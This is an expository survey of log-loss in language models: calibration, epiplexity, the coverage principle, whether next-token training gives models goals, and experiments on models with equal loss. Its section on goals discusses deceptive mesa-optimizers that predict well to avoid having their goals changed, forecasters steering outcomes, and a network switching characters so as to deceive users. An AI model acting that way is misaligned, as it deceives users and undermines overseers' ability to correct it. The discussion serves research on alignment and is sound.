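An equal-perplexity curve shows all the combinations of accuracy and confidence with the same L. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 60% has a loss of 0.80 bits. These models have the same loss:

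| Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 60% | 90% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 90% | 80% |
| 99% | 88% |
| 99.9% | 92% |

Someone who picks the model with the lowest loss would prefer one with 81% accuracy and 90% confidence to the original, which is right more often. They would also prefer a model that guesses at random with 60% confidence, which has a loss of 1.03 bits, to one that is right 80% of the time with 99% confidence, which has a loss of 1.34 bits. At 100% confidence, a single error makes the loss infinite.

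Rescaling a model's confidence can lower its log-loss without changing any of its top answers. A measure of probabilities should depend on confidence, since a model that is right 90% of the time should report 90%. But people who use only the model's top answer gain nothing from this reduction in loss.

To see how often choosing a model by its loss gives the wrong one in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits has an odd number of ones. They saved a version of the model every 100 steps. On new strings of these lengths, lower loss went closely with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, so versions with higher loss tended to be more accurate. The most accurate version on these longer strings had one of the worst losses, because it was very confident even when wrong, and log-loss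 penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Loss is therefore much less reliable for choosing between models when the test data differ from the training data.

### Epiplexity

Log-loss also doesn't measure how much a model had to learn. A model learns almost nothing from a text that repeats one word and nothing from random bits, but its loss is near zero on the first and high on the second. Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", to measure the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data, separately from the content that looks random to that learner.

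The definition is a two-part code with a time limit. Let X be a random dataset, and consider all programs P that can generate such data and compute its probabilities within T steps. Choose the program that minimizes

length of P in bits + average of log₂ (1 ÷ P(X))

The length of this program is the epiplexity of the data. The second term, calculated for the same program, is the time-bounded entropy, which corresponds to log-loss.

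The time limit changes what counts as random. The Shannon entropy of a secure pseudorandom generator's output is at most the length of its key. But Finzi and colleagues proved that for programs limited to polynomial time, n bits of this output have almost n bits of time-bounded entropy and almost constant epiplexity, so such programs can learn almost nothing from them.

Two more theorems assume that suitable one-way functions exist. The first shows that some data have an epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of their length. Logarithmic growth is much slower than the growth estimated for natural data. The second shows that the order of the data matters. If Y is the output of a one-way permutation applied to a random X, then with limited computing time, predicting Y first and X second takes more bits in total than predicting them in the opposite order, as with the hash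 page. Without a time limit, the chain rule makes the two totals equal.

Nobody can search all programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity from training runs. A simple heuristic is to measure the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss averages 6 bits per token over the first 100 million tokens and stays at 4 bits for the next 900 million, this area is (6 − 4) × 100 million = 200 million bits, or 25 MB. A more rigorous method, which adds up the KL divergences between a teacher model and a student model, usually gives values several times smaller but tends to rank datasets similarly.

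#### Does more structure mean more ability?

In one test, the researchers trained models on chess games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position, which can be worked out from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to infer the moves that led to it. The second format led to a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the models trained on it did about as well as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. In this test, a higher loss went with more transferable ability, though the two losses were measured on text in different orders.

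Finzi and colleagues also compared web text, chess games and small images. Web text had the highest epiplexity, while more than 99% of the information in the images was random. They suggest this difference helps explain why training on text transfers so widely. In another comparison, a method that favors data with quickly falling loss led to higher epiplexity than ordinary sampling and better results on seven tasks.

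A gap between loss and learned structure therefore occurs in practice, at least in small models. But epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, regardless of what that structure is about. The researchers stress that a high value does not guarantee success at any specific task.

### The coverage principle

A high loss does not prove a lack of ability either. An expert who could answer any question but never used the letter Z would give the word "zebra" zero probability, and so would have an infinite loss as a predictor of ordinary text. A language model avoids infinite loss because softmax never outputs exactly zero, but a milder version of the problem is common. An assistant that has learned to answer in one style is usually worse than its base model at predicting text in other styles.

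Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, developed a measure that is less sensitive to such failures. It applies to methods that let a model try many answers and use the good ones. The simplest, Best-of-N, samples N answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. This works only if a good answer turns up among the N, so good answers need a probability of roughly 1/N or more. For a prompt and an answer drawn from the data, the coverage profile is

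Cov_N = probability that (answer's probability in the data ÷ its probability under the model) ≥ N

Lower is better. If 5% of answers contain a Z, the expert's Cov_N can be as low as 5%, despite the infinite loss.

KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, whereas Cov_N measures how often the ratio is large. Suppose that each prompt has one right answer, which the data always give. Model A is certain of it for 99% of prompts but gives it a probability of only e^−500 for the rest. Model B gives it a probability of 1/148 for every prompt. Both have a divergence of 5 nats per answer:

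| Model | Right with 1 attempt | Right with 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 99% |
| B | 0.7% | 99.9% |

Chen and colleagues proved that good coverage is sufficient for Best-of-N to work well. If Cov_M is at most 1/2 and N is at least 2M × ln(1/ε), the average reward is at most Cov_M + ε below that of the reference answers. With M = 100, Cov_M = 3% and ε = 1%, about 920 attempts limit the shortfall to 4 percentage points. Good coverage is also necessary in the worst case, because for every model there is some task on which the shortfall is at least half of Cov_2N.

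#### Why log-loss training can still give good coverage

A low divergence does guarantee some coverage:

Cov_N ≤ KL ÷ (ln N − 1), with KL in nats per answer

But the bound is weak. With a divergence of 5 nats, it takes about 10^22 attempts to guarantee a Cov_N of 10%, and the divergence usually grows with the length of the answer. The main theorem gives a better guarantee, which has no explicit dependence on length. For a finite set of K possible models and n training examples, the model with the lowest training loss satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constant factors,

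Cov_N ≤ ln K ÷ (n ln N) + (ln K′ + ln(1/δ)) ÷ n

Here K′ is the number of models needed to represent the whole set when two models count as the same if their log-probabilities for every answer differ by less than a small multiple of ln N. K′ can be far smaller than K. The idea behind the proof is that each training answer whose probability the model underestimates by a factor of at least N adds at least ln N to its loss relative to the true distribution. A model with many such answers would have a higher training loss than the true distribution, so it can't have the lowest loss.

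The theorem assumes that one of the available models matches the data exactly, which is unlikely for real text. It also assumes that training finds the lowest loss. Chen and colleagues proved that coverage can get worse as sequences get longer when a simplified type of language model is trained with ordinary gradient descent, and that limiting the size of each training step avoids this. Connecting coverage to a task also requires assuming that the data contain good answers to the task and that its prompts resemble those in training.

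#### When lower loss means worse coverage

In an experiment on finding paths through graphs, the loss kept falling while coverage, the chance that at least one of several attempts is right, first rose and then fell. The training paths followed one rule for 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule for the other 10%, and telling the two types apart was too hard for the model. Suppose, as a simplification, that there are only two paths to choose from, one for each rule. A model that gives each path a probability of 50% has a loss of 1 bit. A model that gives the common type's path 90% has a loss of 0.47 bits. With ten attempts per graph, however, the first model finds the right path 99.9% of the time and the second only 96.5%, because the second rarely tries the path that is right for the less common type. With one attempt, the second model does better, at 82% compared with 50%.

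The same conflict is likely in practice when the data mixes cases that a model can't tell apart and the later method relies on many attempts. Its effect on reinforcement learning is less clear, since the minimal conditions for that training to succeed are unknown, according to Chen and colleagues.

Developers can't measure coverage directly, because it depends on the true probabilities of the data. Chen and colleagues suggest a tournament between saved versions of a model instead. For each version, developers count the held-out answers to which a rival gives at least N times as much probability. They repeat this for every rival and choose the version whose highest count is lowest. In the graph experiment, this method chose versions that did better with Best-of-N than the versions with the lowest loss.

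## What the objective implies about a model's goals

A language model trained to minimize next-token log-loss does not necessarily have the goal of predicting the next token, though people often conclude that it does. The objective is the quantity that the training program lowers. The model's behavior is the probabilities it outputs and the text a program generates from them. A goal is an outcome that a system reliably steers toward across situations. We can infer a lot from a low loss about the model's behavior on text like the training data, but a model can reach that loss with many different goals or with none.

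### Being optimized is not the same as optimizing

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses a bottle cap to illustrate the difference between being optimized and being an optimizer. A cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer looked for a shape that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything. The paper calls a system an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, so we can't tell from its behavior alone. Being an optimizer is also narrower than having a goal, since a thermostat steers a room toward 20 degrees without searching.

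Training is a search through possible weights, with log-loss as its objective. If the network it finds is also an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimizer and its own objective the mesa-objective. No one specifies the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to work in training. For example, an agent might be rewarded for reaching the door in mazes where every door is red. An agent that heads for doors and one that heads for red things would get identical scores in these mazes, but they would behave differently in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

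Evolution is a loose analogy. It favored organisms that spread their genes, yet people rarely care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) disputes the common argument that reinforcement learning will produce systems that aim for reward because it selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If a robot gets a reward exactly when it puts trash in a can, selecting for reward also selects for putting trash in cans. The reward changes the weights so that similar actions become more likely in similar situations.

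Turner adds that a similar lesson applies to loss signals. In next-token training, the network doesn't receive the loss as an input, because a separate program computes it and adjusts the weights. When the finished model writes new text, there is usually no loss, since there is no real next token to compare with. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a target state, which guides what an agent does, from a success metric, which guides how it learns. Once training stops, only a target state can still guide the model.

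Turner's essay covers one family of reinforcement learning methods, and he had not yet analyzed what changes when that training starts from a pretrained language model. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner accepts that some designs, such as the theoretical agent AIXI, explicitly maximize reward. So the argument shows only that a system need not pursue the quantity it was trained on. A model whose goal was accurate prediction would also get a low log-loss.

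The blogger Scott Alexander makes a related point in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. A person is a next-sensation predictor in the same sense that an AI is a next-token predictor, but few people would describe human goals that way.

### What training on fixed text rewards

For a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the total loss is

−Σ log q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Every x in this formula comes from existing text, regardless of what the model predicted earlier. Steering toward text that is easy to predict therefore does not reduce a model's loss.

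Suppose that half of the texts in the data continue with A and the other half with B. The text after A is completely predictable, while the text after B has a loss of 10 bits even for a perfect predictor. A model with the right probabilities has an average loss of 1 bit on the choice between A and B and 5 bits on the rest, for a total of 6. A second model favors the predictable texts by giving A a probability of 99%. Half of the texts still continue with B, so its average loss on the rest is still 5 bits, while its average loss on the choice rises to 3.3 bits.

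If training scored the models on text they had written themselves, the result would be reversed. The second model would write B only 1% of the time, so its loss would be 0.08 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.18 bits. The first model's loss would still be 6 bits. This is one reason to distinguish training from text generation when discussing next-token prediction, as Bachmann and Nagarajan recommend.

#### Early work that helps later predictions

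*How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this property of training consequence-blindness. The post stresses that training still rewards some kinds of preparation for the future. For example, a model that predicts the next move in a chess game does better if it works out how the opponent could reply. It uses these possible replies to predict the current move, without influencing how the game goes.

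Training also favors computation at one token that only helps predict later ones. Each position can use intermediate results from earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. Training adjusts the weights to lower the combined loss over all positions, so the network may predict the current token slightly less accurately in order to predict later ones better. For instance, researchers have found that models look up facts about the Eiffel Tower as soon as the name appears, even though the next word is probably "is".

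To measure how much this preparation matters, the post's author and colleagues trained four ordinary Transformers and four in which training could not adjust earlier computation to help later predictions. The restriction made little difference at 117 million weights, but it hurt performance more as the models grew, up to 1.5 billion weights. They published no figures and describe the experiments as preliminary.

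An example from the comments on the post shows when training can lead a model to compute something useful for a later prediction. Suppose a text contains the number 10, then the 10th Fibonacci number, 55, and then the 11th, 89. One part of a model predicts the 55, and another part, too small to work out Fibonacci numbers by itself, predicts the 89. If the first part wrote 55.0000000000034, with the 9th number, 34, hidden in the decimals, the second part would only have to add 55 and 34. Training doesn't reward this, because the second part always gets the real "55" from the text, and the extra decimals make the first prediction worse. But if both parts rely on a shared component that reads the 10, training can lead that component to pass the 34 along internally.

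### When a prediction changes the outcome

The argument about fixed text no longer holds once a model's predictions affect what they are scored against. Suppose that a forecaster publishes a probability q for some event, and that people react in such a way that the event's real probability becomes exactly q. The expected log-loss is then

−q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

Every forecast is now accurate, with a KL divergence of zero, but the losses differ:

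| Forecast q | Real probability | Expected log-loss, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

The proof that log-loss has a single optimum assumed that the data distribution doesn't depend on the model's predictions. Here the forecast determines the distribution, so a forecaster chosen for low loss would predict an outcome with near-certainty, which would make that outcome nearly certain.

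When a forecast has a weaker influence on the event, the forecast with the lowest loss can even be wrong. Suppose the event's real probability is 0.1 + 0.8q, where q is the forecast. The only accurate forecast is 50%, which has a loss of 1 bit. A forecast of about 96% has the lowest loss, 0.66 bits, but the event then happens 87% of the time, so the forecast is 9 percentage points too high.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts stock prices for people who trade on its predictions. If it forecasts a fall, they sell, and the price falls. Knowing that the forecast could cause the fall doesn't necessarily stop them, because each shareholder who hears it is still better off selling. The researchers worry that a predictor that chose forecasts because they would make themselves come true would push the world toward predictable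 states, and they note that dead people are easier to predict than live ones.

It is unclear whether next-token training produces such a predictor. The model's predictions never influenced the training text, so training never rewarded it for taking that influence into account. But training never rewarded ignoring the influence either, because the text contains no cases in which a prediction should have had an effect and didn't. The result depends on how the model generalizes. The text does include many examples of people reasoning about the effects of their own forecasts, which a model may learn to imitate.

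Training on text written by earlier models further weakens the assumption that the data is fixed. In the extreme case, a model recognizes the text it is continuing as its own. Whatever it writes next is then a correct prediction, so the goal of predicting accurately no longer favors one output over another.

Hubinger and colleagues consider asking the model about a world in which nobody reads its prediction. People could commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, and include that result in the prompt. However, other AI systems in the predicted world might still guess what the model would have said and act on that. The researchers conclude that, for this to work, the predicted world would probably have to contain no powerful AI.

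### The model as a simulator of characters

One influential view is that a base model has no goals of its own and simulates characters that do. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continuing a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, the model has to track two people with conflicting goals. It has David write a lukewarm reference, but nothing suggests that the model shares his goal.

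On this view, the model has no preference among the goals of the people whose writing it predicts. The training text includes writing by people with many different goals, as well as passages that express no goal, such as dates and tables. A model that consistently favored one outcome would predict this text badly. Hubinger and colleagues broadly accept the prediction orthogonality thesis, the principle that a predictor can simulate agents with any objective, whatever its own objective is.

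One objection is that we would also expect an agent whose only goal was accurate prediction to write every character faithfully. Defenders reply that such an agent should try to make its text easier to predict, and training on fixed text gives a model no reason to do that. We therefore don't need to assume that the model is this kind of agent, though the possibility isn't ruled out.

Critics also think the word "simulator" suggests too much about how the network works. For example, simulating the author doesn't help the model predict the page of hashes and passwords, because the author started with the passwords and never had to recover them from the hashes. Defenders answer that the model simulates the text rather than its author, and that the network supplies the rule for getting from one token to the next. This fairly describes how a base model writes, but it gives us little information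 about the computation inside the network, where a goal would have to be.

### Using a predictor by careful conditioning

If a model is only a predictor, it might be possible to get useful work from it without giving it any goals. Hubinger and colleagues treat a language model as a predictor of what a "camera" will show, where the camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. The prompt contains what the camera has shown so far, and the model predicts what comes next. They propose choosing prompts whose most likely continuation is something valuable that people would write, such as good research on AI safety. The main argument for this approach is that prediction is a simple objective, so training seems more likely to produce a model that pursues it than one that pursues a more complicated aim.

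A prompt determines what a text looks like but not whether it is right. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that there was no single solution. With "ARC Technical Report" added to the title, it claimed that the report contained a full solution but gave only a general outline.

A more serious hazard is that the most likely author of the text may be another AI. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from human players in 1990, but from a machine by 2022. Similarly, suppose AI systems write 1% of the papers in some field, but an AI paper is 100 times as likely as a human one to be outstanding. A model asked for an outstanding paper should then assign about a 50% probability to the author being an AI. If the model predicts that this AI is hostile, it will imitate what a hostile AI would publish, and even a poor imitation could mislead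 readers.

The researchers admit that this limits what the method can achieve. Predicting the future is fairly safe if hostile AI is unlikely to appear anyway, but the method fails if hostile AI is likely, which is when people need it. They therefore suggest asking only for work that humans could plausibly produce, and they think the approach can compete with building agents within that limit. It still requires the model to be a predictor, which they treat as an assumption to be checked.

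### Post-training as the selection of a character

Most people use models after post-training, which rewards certain answers and so could create goals that the base model never had. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic think post-training mostly selects and refines a persona, or character, that the model can already simulate. They call this persona the Assistant. When Claude pursues a goal, they would attribute it mainly to the Assistant, much as readers attribute goals to a character in a novel and not to the paper the novel is printed on.

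Their best theoretical argument is that this is the easiest way for a network to fit the post-training data. The base model can already represent people who pursue goals in many situations. Post-training consists almost entirely of conversations in which the Assistant acts as a helpful and knowledgeable person might, so adjusting an existing character requires less change than building a new source of goals. Evolution similarly adapted the same forelimb bones to different uses in different animals. This view would also explain why training on insecure code can make an assistant hostile in unrelated conversations.

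Reinforcement learning, however, can produce goal-directed behavior without any characters to draw on. Networks that started from random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without seeing any human games. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would make goals that don't come from characters more likely, though they did not find their explanatory model less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

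The network that produces the Assistant might have goals of its own, to varying degrees. At one end of the range, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it has alien goals and only plays the Assistant, which people often illustrate as a masked monster called a shoggoth. In between, the network might learn a simple rule for switching between characters. Suppose it can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, and that post-training rewards it for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to have Alice lie, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, which would deceive users even though neither character lies.

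One experiment shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own turns. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin toss decides between a probability problem, which the model tends to prefer, and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result. The model continued with "heads", which leads to the probability problem, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. The same tendency appeared across 50 variants, while the base model typically gave each result about 50%.

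This result rules out the idea that the post-trained model simply predicts ordinary text, since it was completing the user's message and the outcome of a real coin flip doesn't depend on which task comes next. The network itself may have acquired the preference, it may have learned to tell stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or the Assistant's traits may affect whatever the network writes. The researchers don't think their evidence shows which explanation is right.

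### Search inside a predictor

A strong predictor might also contain goal-directed search, even though nobody designed it to. A model predicting tomorrow's forum posts can't work through everything happening in the world, so it has to choose what to consider. Hubinger and colleagues think that any competent predictor probably needs some optimization to manage its own computation, and that predicting people who plan also requires some. By their definition, such a predictor would be a mesa-optimizer.

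Several kinds of system could do very well at next-token prediction. One is a plain predictive model of the world. Another is an agent that tries to minimize its log-loss. A third is an agent that cares about long-run accuracy and might accept a bad prediction now to make later ones easier. The most worrying is a deceptive agent, which has an unrelated goal and predicts well only so that training doesn't change that goal.

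Searching in order to predict is very different from having an agent's goals. A program can search through chess moves to predict a grandmaster's next one without any preference about who wins. Hubinger and colleagues conceded in 2019 that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent objectives. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues judged the case for deception substantially weaker for predictive models than in the usual picture. Still, *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that a training objective that ignores consequences does not guarantee a model that ignores them.

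### Which of these claims log-loss could test

Log-loss can test claims about the probabilities a model gives to particular texts, but most of the disagreement about a model's goals is over what produces those probabilities or what the model would do in other situations.

| Claim | Could log-loss confirm it? | Could log-loss refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| A base model can simulate many characters | Largely, if the loss is low on text by and about them | Yes, if the loss on such text is high |
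| A base model has no goals of its own | No | No, though unexpected losses could be a clue |
| Careful conditioning is safe | No | No, since an accurate prediction can itself be dangerous |
| Post-training only selects an existing character | No | Only in its strictest form |
| A predictor contains search | Sometimes, if nothing else could predict the text | No |
| A predictor has goals in the world | No | No |

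The coin experiment shows how log-loss can refute a strict claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads" and "tails" probabilities of about 98.9% and 1.1%, counting only those two answers. On real messages with fair coins, those predictions would have a log-loss of 3.2 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for a predictor with the right probabilities. Such messages are too rare to affect the average loss, so only a test on them would reveal the difference.

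Log-loss generally doesn't reveal how a model computes its predictions, but search is a partial exception. Some tasks, such as filling in missing bits in a rule 30 cellular automaton, seem to require trying out possibilities. Low loss on such a task is evidence that the model searches, but it could be searching only to make the prediction.

Log-loss gives no such clue about a model's goals in the world. A deceptive agent that predicts perfectly to get through training has the same loss as a perfect predictor with no goals, both on the training text and on any held-out text where it continues to predict perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues expect that even telling apart two honest kinds of predictor will require interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations.

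## Experiments on models with equal log-loss

To test whether log-loss determines how well a model does on every task, researchers compare models that have the same loss but differ in, for instance, size, architecture, training text or training method. Models trained on the same text by ordinary methods usually do about equally well on downstream tasks when their losses match. Models with equal loss can still perform differently when their training text differs, when someone alters the weights after training, or when the loss is already very near its minimum.

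### Perfect predictions with different features

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Liu, Xie and colleagues trained networks whose predictions were almost perfect and found that they had still learned different things. Nobody knows the true probabilities of real text, so the researchers generated three datasets whose probabilities they could compute. The first came from a random grammar that builds sentences of up to 32 tokens as trees of hidden categories. The second came from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and produces a token in each. The third came from a 125-million-weight version of the language model OPT. The networks learned to fill in a masked token instead of predicting the next one, but the score was still log-loss and its minimum was still the entropy, which was 3.196 for text from the grammar.

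The downstream task was to identify which of the grammar's 50 hidden categories had generated a stretch of text. The stretch was a whole sentence in task A and 16 tokens in task B. The researchers froze each network and trained a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its activations, the numbers that its layers compute.

| Model | Log-loss | Task A, % right | Task B, % right |
|---|---|---|---|
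| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The two trained networks had the same design. Adversarial training lowered the log-loss as usual, but also pushed the network toward activations on which a probe performs poorly. This lowered the score on each task by about seven points and left the loss almost unchanged. The lookup table is a hypothetical network that outputs exactly the right probabilities and gives the probe no other information. It has the lowest possible loss and the lowest scores, so accurate probabilities alone don't explain why trained networks are useful for other tasks.

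The other two comparisons used only ordinary training. At nearly the same loss, larger networks were more accurate than smaller ones by 6.9 points on text from the grammar, 4.5 on text from the Markov model and 2.0 on text from OPT. Accuracy also kept rising after the loss had stopped falling, by 1.6 points for the grammar and 4.0 for the Markov model.

Liu and colleagues explain all this by flatness. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. If every weight at a minimum receives an independent random change with variance σ², the loss rises on average by about

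½ × σ² × Tr(H)

where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives and Tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal entries. A smaller Tr(H) means a flatter solution.

Training keeps moving the weights even when the predictions are perfect. For the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, a model that gives heads exactly 90% still gets a push of 0.1 toward heads after each head and 0.9 toward tails after each tail. The pushes cancel on average, but each one still moves the weights. Liu and colleagues proved that, with small enough training steps, this noise carries a network along the set of perfect solutions toward flatter ones. Their measurements of Tr(H), which is lower for flatter solutions, fit the theory. It was 8.0 after ordinary training and 19.3 after adversarial training, and it fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as the networks grew. The theory predicts this drop with size because a larger network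 can reproduce any smaller one of the same family, so it has at least as flat a solution available.

For a toy language of matching brackets, they also proved that the flattest solution counts the brackets, while sharper ones in effect memorize the answers. Only the counting solution is guaranteed to transfer to random strings. In the other experiments, flatness correlated with accuracy, which doesn't prove that one caused the other.

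### Loss-to-loss curves

Later studies used real text, where the loss still has room to fall. They plot a model's loss on its training text, or on similar held-out text, against its loss on a downstream task. The task loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer after reading the question. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six datasets and found that the points follow a simple curve:

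task loss = K × (training loss − E)^κ + E′

E is the estimated lowest loss that such models could reach on the training text, E′ is the loss they would still have on the task at that point, and K and κ determine the shape of the curve. The exponent κ shows when progress on the training text pays off. With K = 1, take a model that starts 1 nat above E and improves by half a nat twice:

| Exponent κ | Fall in task loss, first half nat | Fall in task loss, second half nat |
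|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

For question-answering tasks κ was often below 1, so the last improvements in training loss helped most. The researchers guess that these tasks resemble rare parts of the training text, which a model learns late. For transfer from English web text to computer code, κ was above 1, because once a model is very good at English, further improvement in English helps it little on code. The curves also remained accurate for models trained with 20 times as much computation as any used to fit them.

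#### What moves a model to a different curve

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested what determines the curve by changing one thing at a time, using more than 6,000 model checkpoints. If a change leaves a model on the same curve, a given training loss still goes with the same task loss. Changing the training text moved the curve a lot. Changing the model's size, context length or training settings made almost no difference, and changing the tokenizer made a small one, with losses measured in bits per byte. Even replacing Llama, a Transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different design, hardly moved the curve.

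The table compares models with about 420 million weights after training on 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is web text selected for educational value, C4 is general web text, and the Pile is a mixture of many sources. MMLU consists of exam questions, and HellaSwag consists of questions about how an everyday scene continues.

| Training text | Model | Average loss on general text | Average loss on five tasks | MMLU | HellaSwag |
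|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 3.23 |
| Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average loss on general text, 3.58, but the C4 model has more than twice the loss on exam questions. It does slightly better on HellaSwag, however. Switching between Llama and Mamba on the same training text changes the average task loss by at most 0.16. Of the two models trained on FineWeb-Edu, the one with the higher general loss has the lower task loss.

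These are losses on the right answer, which is weaker evidence than test scores. If a model's probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 2% while its probability for a wrong answer rises from 2% to 5%, its task loss falls but it still picks the wrong answer. Mamba's loss on one set of science questions followed the curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance.

Some models made by other developers also strayed from the curve, possibly because they use the same weights to encode input tokens and to predict the next one. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cite work on networks that gain layers during training, in which the relationship between perplexity and accuracy was quite different.

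#### The perplexity-capability correspondence

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) named this pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence in *Small-Scale Experiments*. Under this correspondence, models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same perplexity. They take it mostly from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, but they also ran a check that measured capability by accuracy instead of loss. They trained hundreds of Transformers with 4 million to 134 million weights. Normalization layers, which rescale the numbers inside the network, came before each main component in some models and after it in others. On several simple tests, including easy science questions, both types followed the same trend of accuracy against loss.

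The correspondence greatly reduces the computation needed to compare designs, since the better design is the one that reaches a given loss with less computation. Lourie and colleagues concluded that normalizing first works better as models grow. The field had originally taken nearly three years to settle that question.

The correspondence between loss and abilities does not make abilities predictable in advance. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. The correspondence can still hold when an ability appears suddenly or gets worse as loss falls, as long as this happens at the same loss in every model. Lourie and colleagues also warn that changing the data breaks the correspondence, so it can't justify comparing models from different companies. Correlations across models are separate evidence for those comparisons.

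### Why Liu's networks differed

Liu and colleagues found that model size matters at equal loss, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that it doesn't. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the loss of Liu's networks was already close to the entropy of their training text. At that point, a network can keep reorganizing its activations without changing the loss. On real text, a small and a large model with the same loss have probably learned roughly the same patterns, and the large one needed less training to do so.

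The tests also differed. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations or trained the whole network further, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues only asked the model for an answer. A loss-to-loss curve might not show a difference of a few points in how well a classifier can use a network's activations.

The adversarial training result shows that the training method can make networks with equal loss differ in usefulness. It doesn't show that this usually happens, because the training was designed to harm performance on the tasks. The result still rules out any theorem that derives a network's usefulness from its loss alone, even for networks with the same design and the same data.

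For large language models, the correspondence is probably the better guide. Scaling-law estimates put Chinchilla 0.16 to 0.25 nats per token above the lowest loss its kind of network could reach, so it was not in the situation Liu and colleagues studied. But most of this evidence comes from networks that are hundreds of times smaller than Chinchilla and even further from the limit. The experiments also cover only base models on fairly simple questions. Post-training changes the activations as well as the outputs, so the differences Liu and colleagues measured could matter more in post-trained models.

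### Models stored at lower precision

Developers often shrink a finished model by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The training data and the network design stay the same, so quantization is a good way to see whether equal damage to the loss means equal damage to abilities. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, tested 27 downloadable models with 0.35 to 14 billion weights on 429 rare English words. Each model had to define every word and, separately, use it in a sentence. Perplexity came from a standard set of Wikipedia text. Two models suffered nearly the same perplexity penalty when the researchers went from 16 bits per weight to about 2.6:

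| Model | Perplexity | Penalty | Added log-loss, nats | Rare words defined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 7.71 → 11.16 | 44.7% | 0.37 | 90% → 87% |
| Granite 4.0-H, 1 billion weights | 11.80 → 17.42 | 47.6% | 0.39 | 84% → 48% |

The shrunken version of Granite could still put almost all of the words into a sentence. At full precision, Granite correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. The shrunken version did not classify "dirge" as an English word, but it still wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

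This pair had equal increases in loss rather than equal losses, and one model is seven times as large as the other. Two Qwen2.5 models with the same tokenizer are a closer match, with almost the same loss. The version with 3 billion weights, reduced to about three bits per weight, had a perplexity of 15.38 and defined 47% of the rare words. The version with half a billion weights, at full precision, had a perplexity of 15.29 and defined 68%.

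Granite's accuracy fell by 44% on rare words but only 12% on common ones, and the smaller drop could be due to chance. Among the rare words it had previously gotten right, it now got 57% of the rarest third wrong and 37% of the least rare third. The average loss over ordinary text can stay nearly the same despite this, because rare words hardly affect it.

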